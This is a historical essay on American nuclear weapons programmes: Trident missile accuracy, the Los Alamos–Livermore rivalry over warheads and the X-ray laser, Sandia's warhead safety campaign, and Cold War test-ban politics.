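McNamara proposed in 1964 that new submarine missiles should also be able to destroy hardened targets. Some naval officers agreed because they feared the Air Force would otherwise take over the most important missions. Civilians in McNamara's own department wanted to stop a large new Air Force missile designed for counterforce, and in 1966 they secured a comparative study, Strat-X, that had to finish before the Air Force could go ahead.

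Lloyd Wilson, a former Polaris engineer, set the rules for the comparison. Candidates had to survive an attack and get through Soviet defences to reach cities and industry, but the ability to destroy silos was optional. The Navy's office had been solving those problems for ten years, and its proposal won in 1968. By writing the criteria, Wilson had made much of the choice before engineers submitted their designs. The winning design led to the missile later called Trident. Graham Spinardi, who wrote a history of the Navy programme, thought the study's main purpose was probably to kill the Air Force missile.

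MacKenzie had this kind of episode in mind in the passage Beauman copied out, where he compares nuclear politics to office politics and finds it "intricate, devious, and boring" to an outsider. Arguing over the terms of a study is neither secret nor sinister. But a reader who knew only the Strat-X result would conclude that submarines were better than silos, when the study had shown that they were better at a particular job.

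The first Trident missile, which entered service in 1979, shows how accuracy can rise when nobody is asking for it. It had the same expected miss as Poseidon, a quarter of a mile, but could fly 4,000 miles instead of 2,500. The office wanted the longer range because it gave submarines more ocean to hide in. To keep the miss the same over that range, the designers had to cut the error from one part in 10,000 of the distance to one part in 16,000, which they did by adding a star-tracker.

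The second Trident missile was different because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted accuracy for its own sake. In 1974 he announced a policy of limited strikes on military targets, which required precise missiles. The Navy's office responded with a booklet about Trident that covered range and submarine safety but not accuracy. Congress refused to fund a second Trident and let the Air Force revive its cancelled missile, which became the MX.

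In 1975 the Defense Department persuaded Congress to pay for a separate programme to improve the accuracy of submarine missiles. The office put the cost at $1.5 billion, a figure Miraglia suspects it inflated on purpose. Schlesinger then pressed the office's director in person. They settled on a better star-tracker, which suited both sides because it would make the missile more accurate and let submarines spend less time checking their position near the surface, where an enemy could most easily find them. The resulting missile, Trident II, was predicted to miss by about 120 metres, close to the figure for the MX.

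Spinardi sees the Navy's history as a largely uncontrolled drift from deterring war towards fighting one. From the same record, Miraglia argues that the Navy's missile office never fully accepted the war-fighting mission. When larger submarines gave the designers more room, they used it to extend the missiles' range rather than to carry more warheads for attacking silos.

They also did little about communications, which mattered for Schlesinger's policy and even more for its successors. Commanders fighting a limited nuclear war need to change targets quickly and know that the submarine has received the order. The office had stopped working on that problem early in the Polaris years and later came to regard two-way contact as impossible. In 1981 Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell, two physicists who advised the Pentagon, proposed a way to achieve it. Small submarines in American coastal waters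 would carry two missiles each and communicate through disposable buoys, which they could trail more than 20 km away on a thin fibre-optic cable. An enemy who found a buoy would learn little about where its submarine was, and would still have dozens of other submarines to find.

Garwin told Miraglia that the Navy and the Air Force had ignored the idea more than rejected it. Garwin is not a neutral judge of his own proposal, and Miraglia found no document in which the Navy's office discussed it. The plan also had drawbacks, as its diesel submarines would have had to come near the surface regularly to recharge their batteries. Still, outsiders worked seriously on a problem that the organisation's own staff no longer saw as theirs.

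Miraglia is persuasive about what the office wanted, but a Soviet general would have cared more about Trident II's 120-metre accuracy, which let it threaten silos whatever its designers intended. The office's public statements also can't be taken at face value, because it needed money from Congress, which was traditionally hostile to counterforce.

### Objections

Schroeer accepts that missile accuracy was never inevitable, but thinks MacKenzie understates the pull of an attractive technology. Engineers had several ways to improve accuracy, including radio, stars, satellites and many designs of gyroscope. MacKenzie takes this variety as evidence against a single natural path. Schroeer replies that all of these methods led to greater accuracy, and that the chance to achieve it by any of them put great pressure on people to try. His main evidence is that the Navy resisted and its missiles still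 became more accurate. On this view, people can refuse a sufficiently "sweet and beautiful" technology, but only with constant effort.

The Navy's record gives this some support. The office dropped its star-tracker in the 1960s, which delayed the Navy's use of the device, but private companies went on improving the technology, and it was mature when the office wanted it for Trident. Later, a change in how one version of Polaris released its warheads unexpectedly reduced the miss distance. The programme's engineers used that gain to make the guidance system smaller and lighter instead of keeping the extra accuracy, much as the engineers at the eight other sites would have done.

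MacKenzie also thought that engineers' power to shape demand was strictly limited. Draper is a good test because hardly anyone had more energy or better contacts. He advised the Navy's office on gyroscopes and attended its meetings in 1957 and 1964, yet the office let its research on hitting military targets lapse in the years between. Persuasion worked best on Air Force officers, who already had targets for which accuracy mattered. An engineer could show them that something was possible and make it look inevitable, but had much less success with customers who had no use for it.

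Spinardi concluded that the technology was neither completely out of control nor very much under control. Miraglia tries to be more precise, and finds that governments controlled it best when they decided which programmes to start or fund and left the engineering alone. In the early 1960s, for example, McNamara's department saw no strategic need for another version of Polaris and refused to pay for one. By the spring of 1963 the Polaris office was moving its researchers to deep-sea rescue equipment, and it might have stopped building missiles altogether if Soviet defences had not created a new problem for it to solve.

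Miraglia regards Schlesinger's argument with the engineers over guidance as only a limited success, because the Navy never got a weapon suited to flexible war plans. This seems a little harsh, since Schlesinger obtained a missile about as accurate as the Air Force's best from an office that had worked toward another purpose for nearly twenty years. The office could want the star-tracker for its own reasons, but it had no such reasons to want two-way communications, which it regarded as another department's job.

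## Two warhead laboratories in competition

Polaris needed a warhead as well as a guidance system, and by the mid-1950s two American laboratories could design one. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952. The University of California ran both for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that supplied the armed services with nuclear weapons. Their jobs and the physics were practically the same, but they went about the work differently.

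The political scientist Sybil Francis (1995) looked for the reason in the laboratories' shared history in her MIT thesis, *Warhead politics*. *Warhead politics* names four influences. The armed services were the customers, so their demand limited what either laboratory could usefully design. An informal rule discouraged the laboratories from duplicating each other's work. Congress wanted them to compete. Livermore was the newcomer, the "second lab", and had to show why the country needed it.

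Together, these conditions made caution a poor strategy for Livermore. A slightly better version of a Los Alamos bomb would have broken the rule against duplication, and an officer who wanted one could go to Los Alamos, which had more experience. Livermore's designers had to offer something Los Alamos wasn't working on, and sometimes Los Alamos had left an idea alone because it looked unlikely to succeed.

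### How Livermore began

The familiar story of Livermore's founding is a quarrel between physicists. Edward Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms as well as splitting heavy ones, and thought Los Alamos was half-hearted about it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war and now advised the AEC, opposed a rival laboratory. Teller had allies in the Air Force. In the closing chapter of *Igniting The Light Elements*, a thesis on the early hydrogen bomb, Anne Fitzpatrick (1998) repeats a story that Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, stood up after a briefing from Teller and said, "give us this weapon and we'll rule the world." The Air Force then threatened to set up a laboratory itself unless the AEC did so first.

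Barton Hacker, Livermore's own historian, thought this account incomplete rather than wrong. His *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (1993) gives a larger part to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. In 1950 Lawrence persuaded the AEC to pay for a particle accelerator, 60 feet across, that would make material for bombs. Berkeley had no room for it, so the builders put it on a disused naval air station at Livermore. It never ran without trouble. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium on the Colorado Plateau, which removed much of the need for the accelerator, and the AEC ended the programme in August 1952. Meanwhile, young Berkeley physicists had used the site to prepare a very successful experiment for a nuclear test in the Pacific.

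When the AEC could no longer resist the pressure for a second laboratory, Lawrence had a site, some buildings and a small staff to offer. Oppenheimer and the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, had been the leading opponents, but both later testified that they had found this combination irresistible. A cheap extension of an existing institution was much harder to refuse than the new institution of unknown size and location they had been arguing about.

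Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 people, a projected budget of $600,000 and no precise mission. Its director, Herbert York, expected it mainly to help Los Alamos with measurements. But its novice designers were soon reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Their first bombs, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini in 1954, released far less energy than they had predicted. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article in the Los Alamos magazine, reports that Los Alamos scientists were gleeful about the Nevada failures.

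The failures did Livermore little harm. By September 1954 it had well over a thousand staff, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Its sponsors were paying to have a competitor as much as for any particular bomb, so the failures threatened its designers less than two bad products would threaten a company.

Francis found a photograph from those years of a weapons developer sitting with his lunch on a several-kiloton suitcase bomb. She told John Markoff of the New York Times that such pictures showed Livermore's approach to design was more casual than that of the more bureaucratic Los Alamos (*Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, 2011). Livermore's tests of small fission bombs in 1955 led to the warhead for Polaris.

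### Teller's offer to the Navy

In the summer of 1956 the Navy sponsored Project Nobska, a study of submarine warfare held at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. On 18 July Teller told the meeting that a much lighter one-megaton warhead, with the energy of a million tons of TNT, was feasible within five years. Somebody asked whether this applied to the Navy's planned ballistic missile, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* gives Teller's answer: "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?"

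Bruce Goodwin, who later headed Livermore's weapons programme, said in Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* (2005) that Teller had offered a bomb between a tenth and a twentieth the size everybody else thought possible. Goodwin called it a "name that tune" moment, after the quiz show in which contestants bid to recognise a song from fewer and fewer notes and the winning bidder must then do it.

Carson Mark, who spoke for Los Alamos, first insisted that it couldn't be done. According to Wikipedia's *Project Nobska*, he eventually conceded that a small enough warhead could yield half a megaton. This may have been the most important result of the exchange, because even the cautious laboratory had given an estimate that made a small missile worth considering. The Navy might not have heard that estimate that day without Teller's bid.

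Teller's promise had some experimental basis. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, a small fission bomb called the primary and a secondary that the primary sets off. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the references to Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, shows that York had written to the AEC days earlier about two ideas that had done well in the latest Nevada tests. One was an egg-shaped primary that would fit in a missile's narrow nose. The other was a spherical secondary with an enriched uranium casing, which promised to double the energy for a given weight but would produce far more fallout. Even so, Harold Brown, who was responsible for Livermore's secondary, was less optimistic than Teller.

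The laboratories' positions probably explain some of the difference in tone. A working warhead would give Livermore its first major weapon, and a failure would leave it roughly where it was. Los Alamos had designed nearly every bomb in the arsenal and had a reputation to lose. When the government began a formal study of the Polaris warhead, Livermore's staff took part enthusiastically, while Los Alamos sent only a token presence.

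A light warhead mattered so much because a rocket's take-off weight rises roughly in proportion to its payload, for a given range and fuel. The Navy had been planning a solid-fuelled version of the Army's Jupiter missile that would have weighed about 80 tons, and a submarine might have carried four of them. Polaris was to weigh less than 14 tons, and the first submarine carried sixteen missiles. Better solid fuel and lighter guidance equipment accounted for part of the weight reduction, but the designers were also relying on a warhead that nobody had yet made. If Livermore had failed, the Navy would have suffered much of the loss.

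The AEC gave Livermore the job in August 1957, with a first operational date of 1963. Two months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the Defense Department asked for the warhead by October 1960. The first submarine went to sea with its missiles in November 1960. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* puts this three years ahead of schedule, while Livermore's account puts it five years ahead because it measures from the planned date for full capability. Published estimates put the first warhead, the W47, at about 600 kilotons, nearer to Mark's half megaton than to Teller's figure. A later version exceeded a megaton.

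### What held up the hydrogen bomb

The rivalry probably did not bring the hydrogen bomb forward, although Washington Monthly, an American political magazine, attributes that view to historians. Los Alamos tested the first American hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, when Livermore had been open for two months. At most, the campaign for a second laboratory may have hurried Los Alamos. Newspapers credited Livermore with the bomb, which Los Alamos scientists resented.

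Teller had taken a determinist view of the bomb long before. In an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, quoted at the start of Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*, he wrote that if the bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. In 1953 he told Congress that the country had lost four years and five months because work had practically stopped between 1945 and 1950.

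In the thesis, Fitzpatrick argues against asking why the hydrogen bomb took so long, because the question assumes there is a normal time for developing one. For most of the 1940s Los Alamos worked on a design called the Super, a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, that a fission bomb would ignite at one end. The theorists needed to know whether the fuel would keep burning along the cylinder, and how much tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, they would have to add to start it. No computer of the time could run the whole calculation. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that doing it by hand would take a very large number of people several years. Los Alamos didn't have enough staff for this, or enough housing for them.

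In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and a few colleagues worked through the ignition calculations by hand. Their results suggested that the Super would need far more tritium than anyone had assumed, and the AEC had no plant designed to make it in quantity. A simulation on the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, persuaded nearly everyone except Teller and John Wheeler that there was no practical way to ignite the Super. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different arrangement, which used radiation from the first stage to compress the fuel, and Los Alamos tested it the following year.

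Political support could not remove these obstacles quickly. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, but Los Alamos still needed almost three years to test a device. Shortages also influenced the form of the bomb. A solid-fuelled device would have been small enough to deliver, but it needed lithium-6, and the AEC began designing a separation plant only in 1951. The first test therefore used liquid deuterium in an apparatus far too large to be a weapon, and Los Alamos did not test a solid-fuelled version until 1954.

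But computing was less decisive than the American case suggests. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen device of its own design, for which teams of people had done the calculations mostly by hand. It got most of its energy from fission and yielded about 400 kilotons, but an aircraft could have carried it much more easily than the American apparatus. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, recalled that they had put minimal effort into the Soviet equivalent of the Super because they could not pursue both.

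Physics and computing power set much of the American pace, but decisions caused several of the shortages. Before 1949 the armed services had not asked for a hydrogen bomb and hardly knew about the research, because the AEC had not told them. Oppenheimer's committee of advisers kept the work going on a small scale, partly because Fermi thought such a hard problem would attract physicists to Los Alamos. Nobody had built tritium plants or enough housing because nobody in authority thought the matter urgent. Fitzpatrick therefore rejects both technological determinism and the opposite explanation, that the bomb was late simply because politicians had no policy for it.

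### Where new weapons began

The hydrogen bomb and Polaris both began with scientists who had an idea and looked for a sponsor. In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that this was the usual American pattern. He compared American and Soviet decisions about nuclear weapons, using sources that included designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence and Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences. American innovations came "from the bottom", from researchers and military officials, while Soviet ones came "from the top", usually in response to something the Americans had done.

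Evangelista attributed the contrast to how each country organised military research. Soviet industry was good at mass-producing fairly simple designs, and central control left researchers little room to promote ideas themselves. An American scientist who failed to interest one sponsor could try another, as Teller did when the AEC resisted a second laboratory but the Air Force didn't.

The pattern has exceptions. James Schlesinger's demand for accurate submarine missiles in the 1970s came from the top, and the first Soviet hydrogen device was an original design, even if the decision to build one was partly a reaction. The American pattern may also have weakened with time. In January 1958 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained to the AEC that the military now told his laboratory what size or shape of bomb to make, which it would never have dreamed of doing until 1952. He feared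 that Los Alamos would become a factory that, like a car maker, boasted every year of improvements that were only new fenders.

Bradbury was describing a supplier losing its monopoly. Officers had to accept a single laboratory's judgement of what was possible, but once there were two, they could ask for something difficult and see which one offered it. Competition probably gave the military more influence over the direction of warhead design, even though the ideas still came from scientists.

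Francis went further, telling Markoff that competition between the laboratories had driven innovation at least as much as competition with the Soviet Union. This is hard to test, because without the Soviet Union neither the money nor the missiles would have existed. The two influences can be partly separated in the case of Polaris, where Teller's 1956 bid helped the Navy choose a small missile and Sputnik brought the missile forward by about three years.

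Without Livermore, a small warhead would probably still have been built. Mark's concession at Woods Hole suggests that Los Alamos could have made one, perhaps a few years later. But the Navy was choosing its missile in 1956. If it had committed to an 80-ton Jupiter, it would have built larger submarines with fewer tubes, and the sunk costs that kept it using solid fuel might also have kept it using large missiles. A warhead delay of a few years could therefore have had a lasting effect on the weapon's design.

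### The X-ray laser

Livermore had benefited from making bold promises, and it depended on new projects for its resources. Dominic Zupo's student thesis on the laboratory, *Eternal Hunger* (2025), argues that this dependence formed its character from the beginning. The thesis also blames Livermore for driving a new Cold War, which its evidence cannot support, but the narrower point helps to explain what happened in the 1980s.

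President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which newspapers called "Star Wars", was a programme to defend the United States against missiles. One of Livermore's contributions was the X-ray laser, a device that would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams aimed at missiles in flight. Roy Woodruff managed the work. Teller and a younger physicist, Lowell Wood, promoted the laser directly to senior officials in Washington.

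Woodruff twice drafted letters to correct what Teller had written, and both times the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance in 1987. In *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, compared Teller's claims with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had been telling the government.

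| Teller's claim | Woodruff's unsent correction | What Livermore's managers told Washington |
|---|---|---|
| December 1983: test results agreed quantitatively with predictions, and the laser was ready for engineering | Agreement was only qualitative, and important physics experiments remained | Woodruff's own memo of January 1984 claimed "excellent quantitative agreement" on two of three measurements |
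| December 1984: the first version, Excalibur, would reach its planned brightness in the foreseeable future | Not this century at current funding, but possible with about $150 million a year | A plan of May 1984 gave a similar forecast |
| December 1984: one module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all Soviet land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The GAO did not check |

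The GAO concluded that the managers had made statements similar to most of the ones Woodruff objected to. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate. It also found that Woodruff had given his views in person to the president's science adviser and the chief arms negotiator, though he left the negotiator nothing in writing.

The GAO's clearance was weaker than it sounds. The GAO used the managers' statements as its standard without judging whether they were correct, and the managers had the same interest in the programme's funding as Teller. They also began to mention the brightness goal of Super-Excalibur, the more powerful version behind the desk claim, shortly after Teller's letters about it, so his optimism may have influenced the standard. The GAO left out the most extravagant claim on the grounds that the device was still mainly a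 theory. Batzel told a congressional committee in 1986 that no data supported the claim.

Wood's briefing to the director of the CIA in April 1985 relied on nuclear test measurements that Livermore found to be wrong and corrected that summer. Most of the scientists the GAO asked thought his statement about the laser's energy matched the uncorrected results, though some said listeners could misunderstand him.

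The Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's laboratories, had already commissioned two reviews, which found that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals. One reviewer, John Foster, had helped found Livermore and had directed it. Foster reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled, but people who had supported the programme had little reason to say they had been fooled.

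Woodruff's career suffered because he objected. In a grievance letter to the president of the University of California, he wrote that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level job. A group of scientists gave a copy to the Los Angeles Times, which reported on it in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Woodruff called the release of information from the letter "totally inappropriate." The newspaper also reported on a university memo about making his complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*. A university spokesman described the dispute as a valid difference of opinion. *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data* reported that the university promised Woodruff a job of suitable status two days after the first article.

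After the GAO reported, the Energy Secretary, John Herrington, sided with Teller. *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, also in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that such matters should be "fought out inside the lab." Woodruff had already tried to do that. In 1989 a congressman asked the GAO to retract its findings, but it refused. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* quotes the GAO as saying that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds, but that it had accurately reported what they said at the time.

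The ambitious promise of an X-ray laser weapon changed what Livermore worked on for years, although nobody ever built one. Encouraging reports about it helped the laboratory win federal money, and the laser's promoters kept their access to the White House. T. A. Heppenheimer's *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab* describes how Teller took Wood there in July 1988 to present another missile defence idea to Reagan.

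### Whether rivals keep each other honest

Teller defended competition between the laboratories long before the laser dispute. Commenting on a quarrel between them in the 1970s, he said that they needed each other "to keep each other honest" (quoted by Bartman). Mark Herrmann, a manager at Livermore, told Bartman that rivalry had produced better ideas and that good ones from both laboratories had ended up in the arsenal. Both men had spent years on one side of the rivalry, but the W47 is a fair example in their favour.

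The case for mutual checking is less clear. According to the US National Academies, formal design competitions between the laboratories were routine during the Cold War, but extensive peer review was less frequent and less formal than it is now, because a nuclear test could settle whether a design worked. Regular reviews became much more important after the United States stopped testing in 1992. Reviewers from a rival laboratory can also be wrong. Around the end of the Cold War, Livermore's reviewers advised against building the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, because they mistakenly thought it was unsafe.

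Greg Mello (1996), a critic of both laboratories, thought their reviews of each other served more to protect programmes and funding than to find faults. His suspicion is reasonable, because two laboratories that depend on the same budget can compete for contracts and still agree that the country needs more weapons research. Their rivalry is therefore more likely to expose waste in particular designs than to show that the whole effort is too large.

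Rivalry gives outsiders someone to ask about a laboratory's problems. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the culture of both laboratories, told Washington Monthly that the best people to ask about what was wrong with a big new facility at Livermore were at Los Alamos, and vice versa. A scientist at the rival laboratory can criticise a project without the permission of the director responsible for it, which Woodruff needed for his letters.

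## Safety features and test limits in the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives inside American warheads. Engineers at a third laboratory, Sandia, in Albuquerque, designed much of the rest, including the electrical system that arms and fires the weapon. In the early 1970s several of them concluded that warheads already in service might go off in a fire or a plane crash. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, spent the rest of his career pressing the government to repair or withdraw those warheads. New weapons could not enter service without his signature, a power that Roy Woodruff did not have at Livermore.

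Over the same decades, people outside the laboratories tried to ban all nuclear tests. Designers relied on tests to show that a new warhead worked, so a ban threatened the laboratories' main work, whereas Peurifoy only wanted them to do that work more safely.

### Switches, fires and odds

In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch, which happened to stay off, had prevented a full nuclear explosion. Charlie Burks, a Sandia engineer, knew of some thirty other incidents in which that type of switch had moved by accident. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 set off the ordinary explosives in several bombs and scattered plutonium nearby.

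Before 1968 the usual requirement was that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation should not exceed one in a million. William Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, noticed that nobody had specified what the figure applied to. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the chance that one of them would go off was about one in a hundred. New criteria in 1968 settled this by limiting the chance to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident.

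Engineers under Stan Spray burned, crushed and baked weapon parts to find out how they failed. A charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it. No one could predict what an older weapon would do in a fire, so the engineers looked for parts that would always fail in the same, harmless way.

By 1972 the laboratories had a system called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It encloses the parts that detonate the bomb in a barrier, which electricity can cross only through two switches called strong links. One closes when the crew enters a code, and the other when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. The system also has a weak link, a part that the bomb needs to detonate and that fails in a fire before the strong links do. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reported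 that tests gave confidence that a single strong link would let power through in less than one in a thousand accidents. Two links bring the odds to one in a million, as long as no single accident makes both fail for the same reason.

The system was fairly simple and cheap. Insensitive high explosive, which Sandia and Los Alamos recommended in the same year, required a larger compromise. Conventional explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 or more, so a warhead that used it would probably survive a crash without scattering plutonium. But it has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead must be bigger and heavier, and Livermore had won the Polaris contract by promising a small, light one.

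### Sixteen years of briefings

When Peurifoy took over weapon development, he read the accident reports, which, he recalled, "scared the hell out of me." In February 1974 he and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, asked Sandia's managers to support refitting the older weapons. Stevens, who later wrote *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), a history of the laboratory's safety work, remembered reactions that "varied from indifference to direct opposition." Some managers thought a refit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been faulty. Others expected new weapons to replace the old ones and wanted to spend the money on research.

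Fowler then put the warning in a letter to the AEC. Peurifoy said this caused "fireworks" in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem. They ordered detailed studies and left the weapons where they were.

The officers who controlled the weapons had reasons to be wary of safety devices. A nuclear weapon has to work whenever a president orders its use and must never go off otherwise, and commanders with bombers on alert worried more about the first requirement. They had also seen a safety device go wrong in the mid-1960s, when a Livermore mechanism meant to make the W47 Polaris warhead safer left the Navy with almost no confidence that the warhead would explode. Livermore spent four years trying to fix the problem, but the government eventually had to replace every warhead.

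Cost was another objection. Peurifoy estimated that the refit would cost roughly $100,000 a weapon, and budget officials put the total for the two most common Air Force bombs at $360 million. The Pentagon's nuclear agency warned that the money would probably come out of funding for future weapons. By Peurifoy's account, the Air Force was happy to have the new devices as long as they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra steps for its crews and no Air Force funding.

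Peurifoy had more power over new weapons, because he had to approve Sandia's part of each one. He refused to approve any that lacked the new devices, and the safety system began to enter the arsenal in the late 1970s. When the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, finally accepted electronic locks on its bombs, Sandia had to build new control boxes for the cockpits. Peurifoy quietly had his engineers include the generator for the safety system's special arming signal.

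He had no such power over weapons that the services already owned, so he tried persuasion. Between 1975 and 1990 his group briefed about 5,000 people, roughly a third of them from outside Sandia, and passed round the scorched circuit boards. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying SRAM-A nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the missiles. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl, but the SRAM-A remained on alert.

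The campaign succeeded only after it reached an official who would have to answer to the president for an accident. In 1988 Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had also worked at the White House, led a review for the Energy Department that criticised the handling of the SRAM-A. Moe briefed officials on it, but little happened. The next spring Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's case and took it to the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, who had not known about it. Watkins raised it with the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, whose department ordered another study.

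The dispute became public in May 1990, when Energy Department officials admitted at a Senate hearing that several types of warhead had had safety problems but insisted that all were now safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut that assurance. The Washington Post ran a series of articles that month, and on 8 June Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert.

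Peurifoy might have found a sponsor sooner. Moe was on the White House staff when the campaign began, and could not remember anyone from Sandia telling him about it. Peurifoy preferred to work through official channels and told the writer Eric Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver. But if he had resigned to campaign from outside, he would have lost his security clearance, and somebody else would have signed for the new weapons.

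Electronic locks, which prevent anyone without the code from firing a weapon, show what an early sponsor could do. Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, described their origin in an interview with Barb Mulkin, *The View from San Diego*. American weapons were stationed in allied countries that might seize them, and Agnew had talked to President Kennedy about the risk. The military fought the locks as an insult to its integrity, but the programme went ahead. The Strategic Air Command still took almost twenty years to accept them on its own bombs.

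### The Drell panel

After the hearings, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the whole arsenal. Drell chaired the panel, which also included Charles Townes and John Foster, the former Livermore director who had reviewed the X-ray laser dispute. They had access to classified data and were hard to dismiss as opponents of nuclear weapons.

Their December 1990 report largely vindicated Peurifoy. Only 52% of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system eighteen years after Sandia developed it, and 25% had insensitive explosive. The panel found "no technical reasons" for further delay. It also had new evidence from the laboratories, which had recently begun using faster computers to simulate accidental explosions in three dimensions instead of two. The simulations showed a higher risk of an unintended nuclear detonation in some warheads than anyone had believed.

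The Trident II was the accurate submarine missile that James Schlesinger had wanted. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for its warhead, the W88, although insensitive explosive was available. By the panel's calculations, switching would have meant slightly less powerful warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety gain insignificant because the missiles would stay at submarine bases and at sea.

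Drell and colleagues doubted that judgement. The warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate, so an accident during loading might set off both. A safer propellant would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4%. The panel recommended an immediate policy review of such missiles, and pointed out that a missile carrying fewer warheads under a future treaty could have all the safety features and fly further than before. The Navy kept the conventional explosive in the W88.

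Much of the improvement elsewhere came from the end of the Cold War. In 1995 *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, which was critical of the laboratories, found that retiring weapons had done much to resolve the panel's concerns. Refitting thousands of old bombs had been expensive in 1974. By 1991 the country no longer wanted many of them, and commanders lost little by giving them up. Peurifoy's most lasting success was probably in the new designs, which he had been able to refuse to sign off on.

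### The first pause in testing

Safety could also be an argument for more nuclear tests, since a safer design might need one. The conflict between limiting tests and improving weapons had already appeared during a pause in testing that began in 1958. President Eisenhower agreed to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union would negotiate, and the United States carried out 13 tests in the week before the deadline. Time's *The Atom* described the pause as frustrating for the specialists at Los Alamos and Livermore. Teller, by then running Livermore, wrote to the AEC in 1959 that his staff were looking for ways to advance weapons technology without tests, though more slowly.

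During the pause in testing, Los Alamos ran hydronuclear experiments, which release little or no nuclear energy. They showed that some weapons then in the arsenal had a "one-point" problem, meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at a single place might cause a nuclear explosion. According to the abstract of the lab's *Hydronuclear experiments*, designers could not make some of the necessary changes until testing resumed.

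In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the testing pause, and France began testing while the other nuclear powers had stopped. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with the largest tests ever conducted, and the United States followed two weeks later. The laboratories had kept their staff and purpose throughout the pause, and had good reason to prepare for testing to resume.

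### Carter and the laboratory directors

In 1977 President Carter proposed a treaty of indefinite length to end all nuclear tests. In a thesis based on government archives, Leonard (2017) reported that Carter cut the length to five years in May 1978 and had privately settled on three by July.

The laboratory directors had no vote in these decisions, but their opinion gave opponents of a test ban a technical argument. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed a ban at a White House meeting in May 1978, partly because the directors believed they could not remain confident in the weapons without tests. The summary also records that the Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, thought a plan to resume testing would make it easier to retain the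 laboratories' staff, and that the meeting agreed that permitting even tiny explosions would help to maintain the laboratories.

Kincade noted in *Banning nuclear tests* that the argument in Washington had moved from whether anyone could detect Soviet cheating to whether American weapons would remain reliable. This change suited the laboratories, because outside seismologists could dispute claims about detecting explosions, but few people without a clearance could dispute claims about ageing warheads. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, still challenged the reliability argument. He asked Carter why nobody had been testing ageing warheads routinely if such tests were critical, and added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the ban, disputed the laboratory directors' belief that the country had to keep the weapons laboratories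 open indefinitely.

Agnew told Mulkin that he and Batzel had turned Carter against the treaty in a meeting of almost two hours. Schlesinger, by then Energy Secretary and responsible for the laboratories, had arranged the meeting. Agnew said they had "influenced Carter with facts," and cited the number of enemies they made as proof that it had worked.

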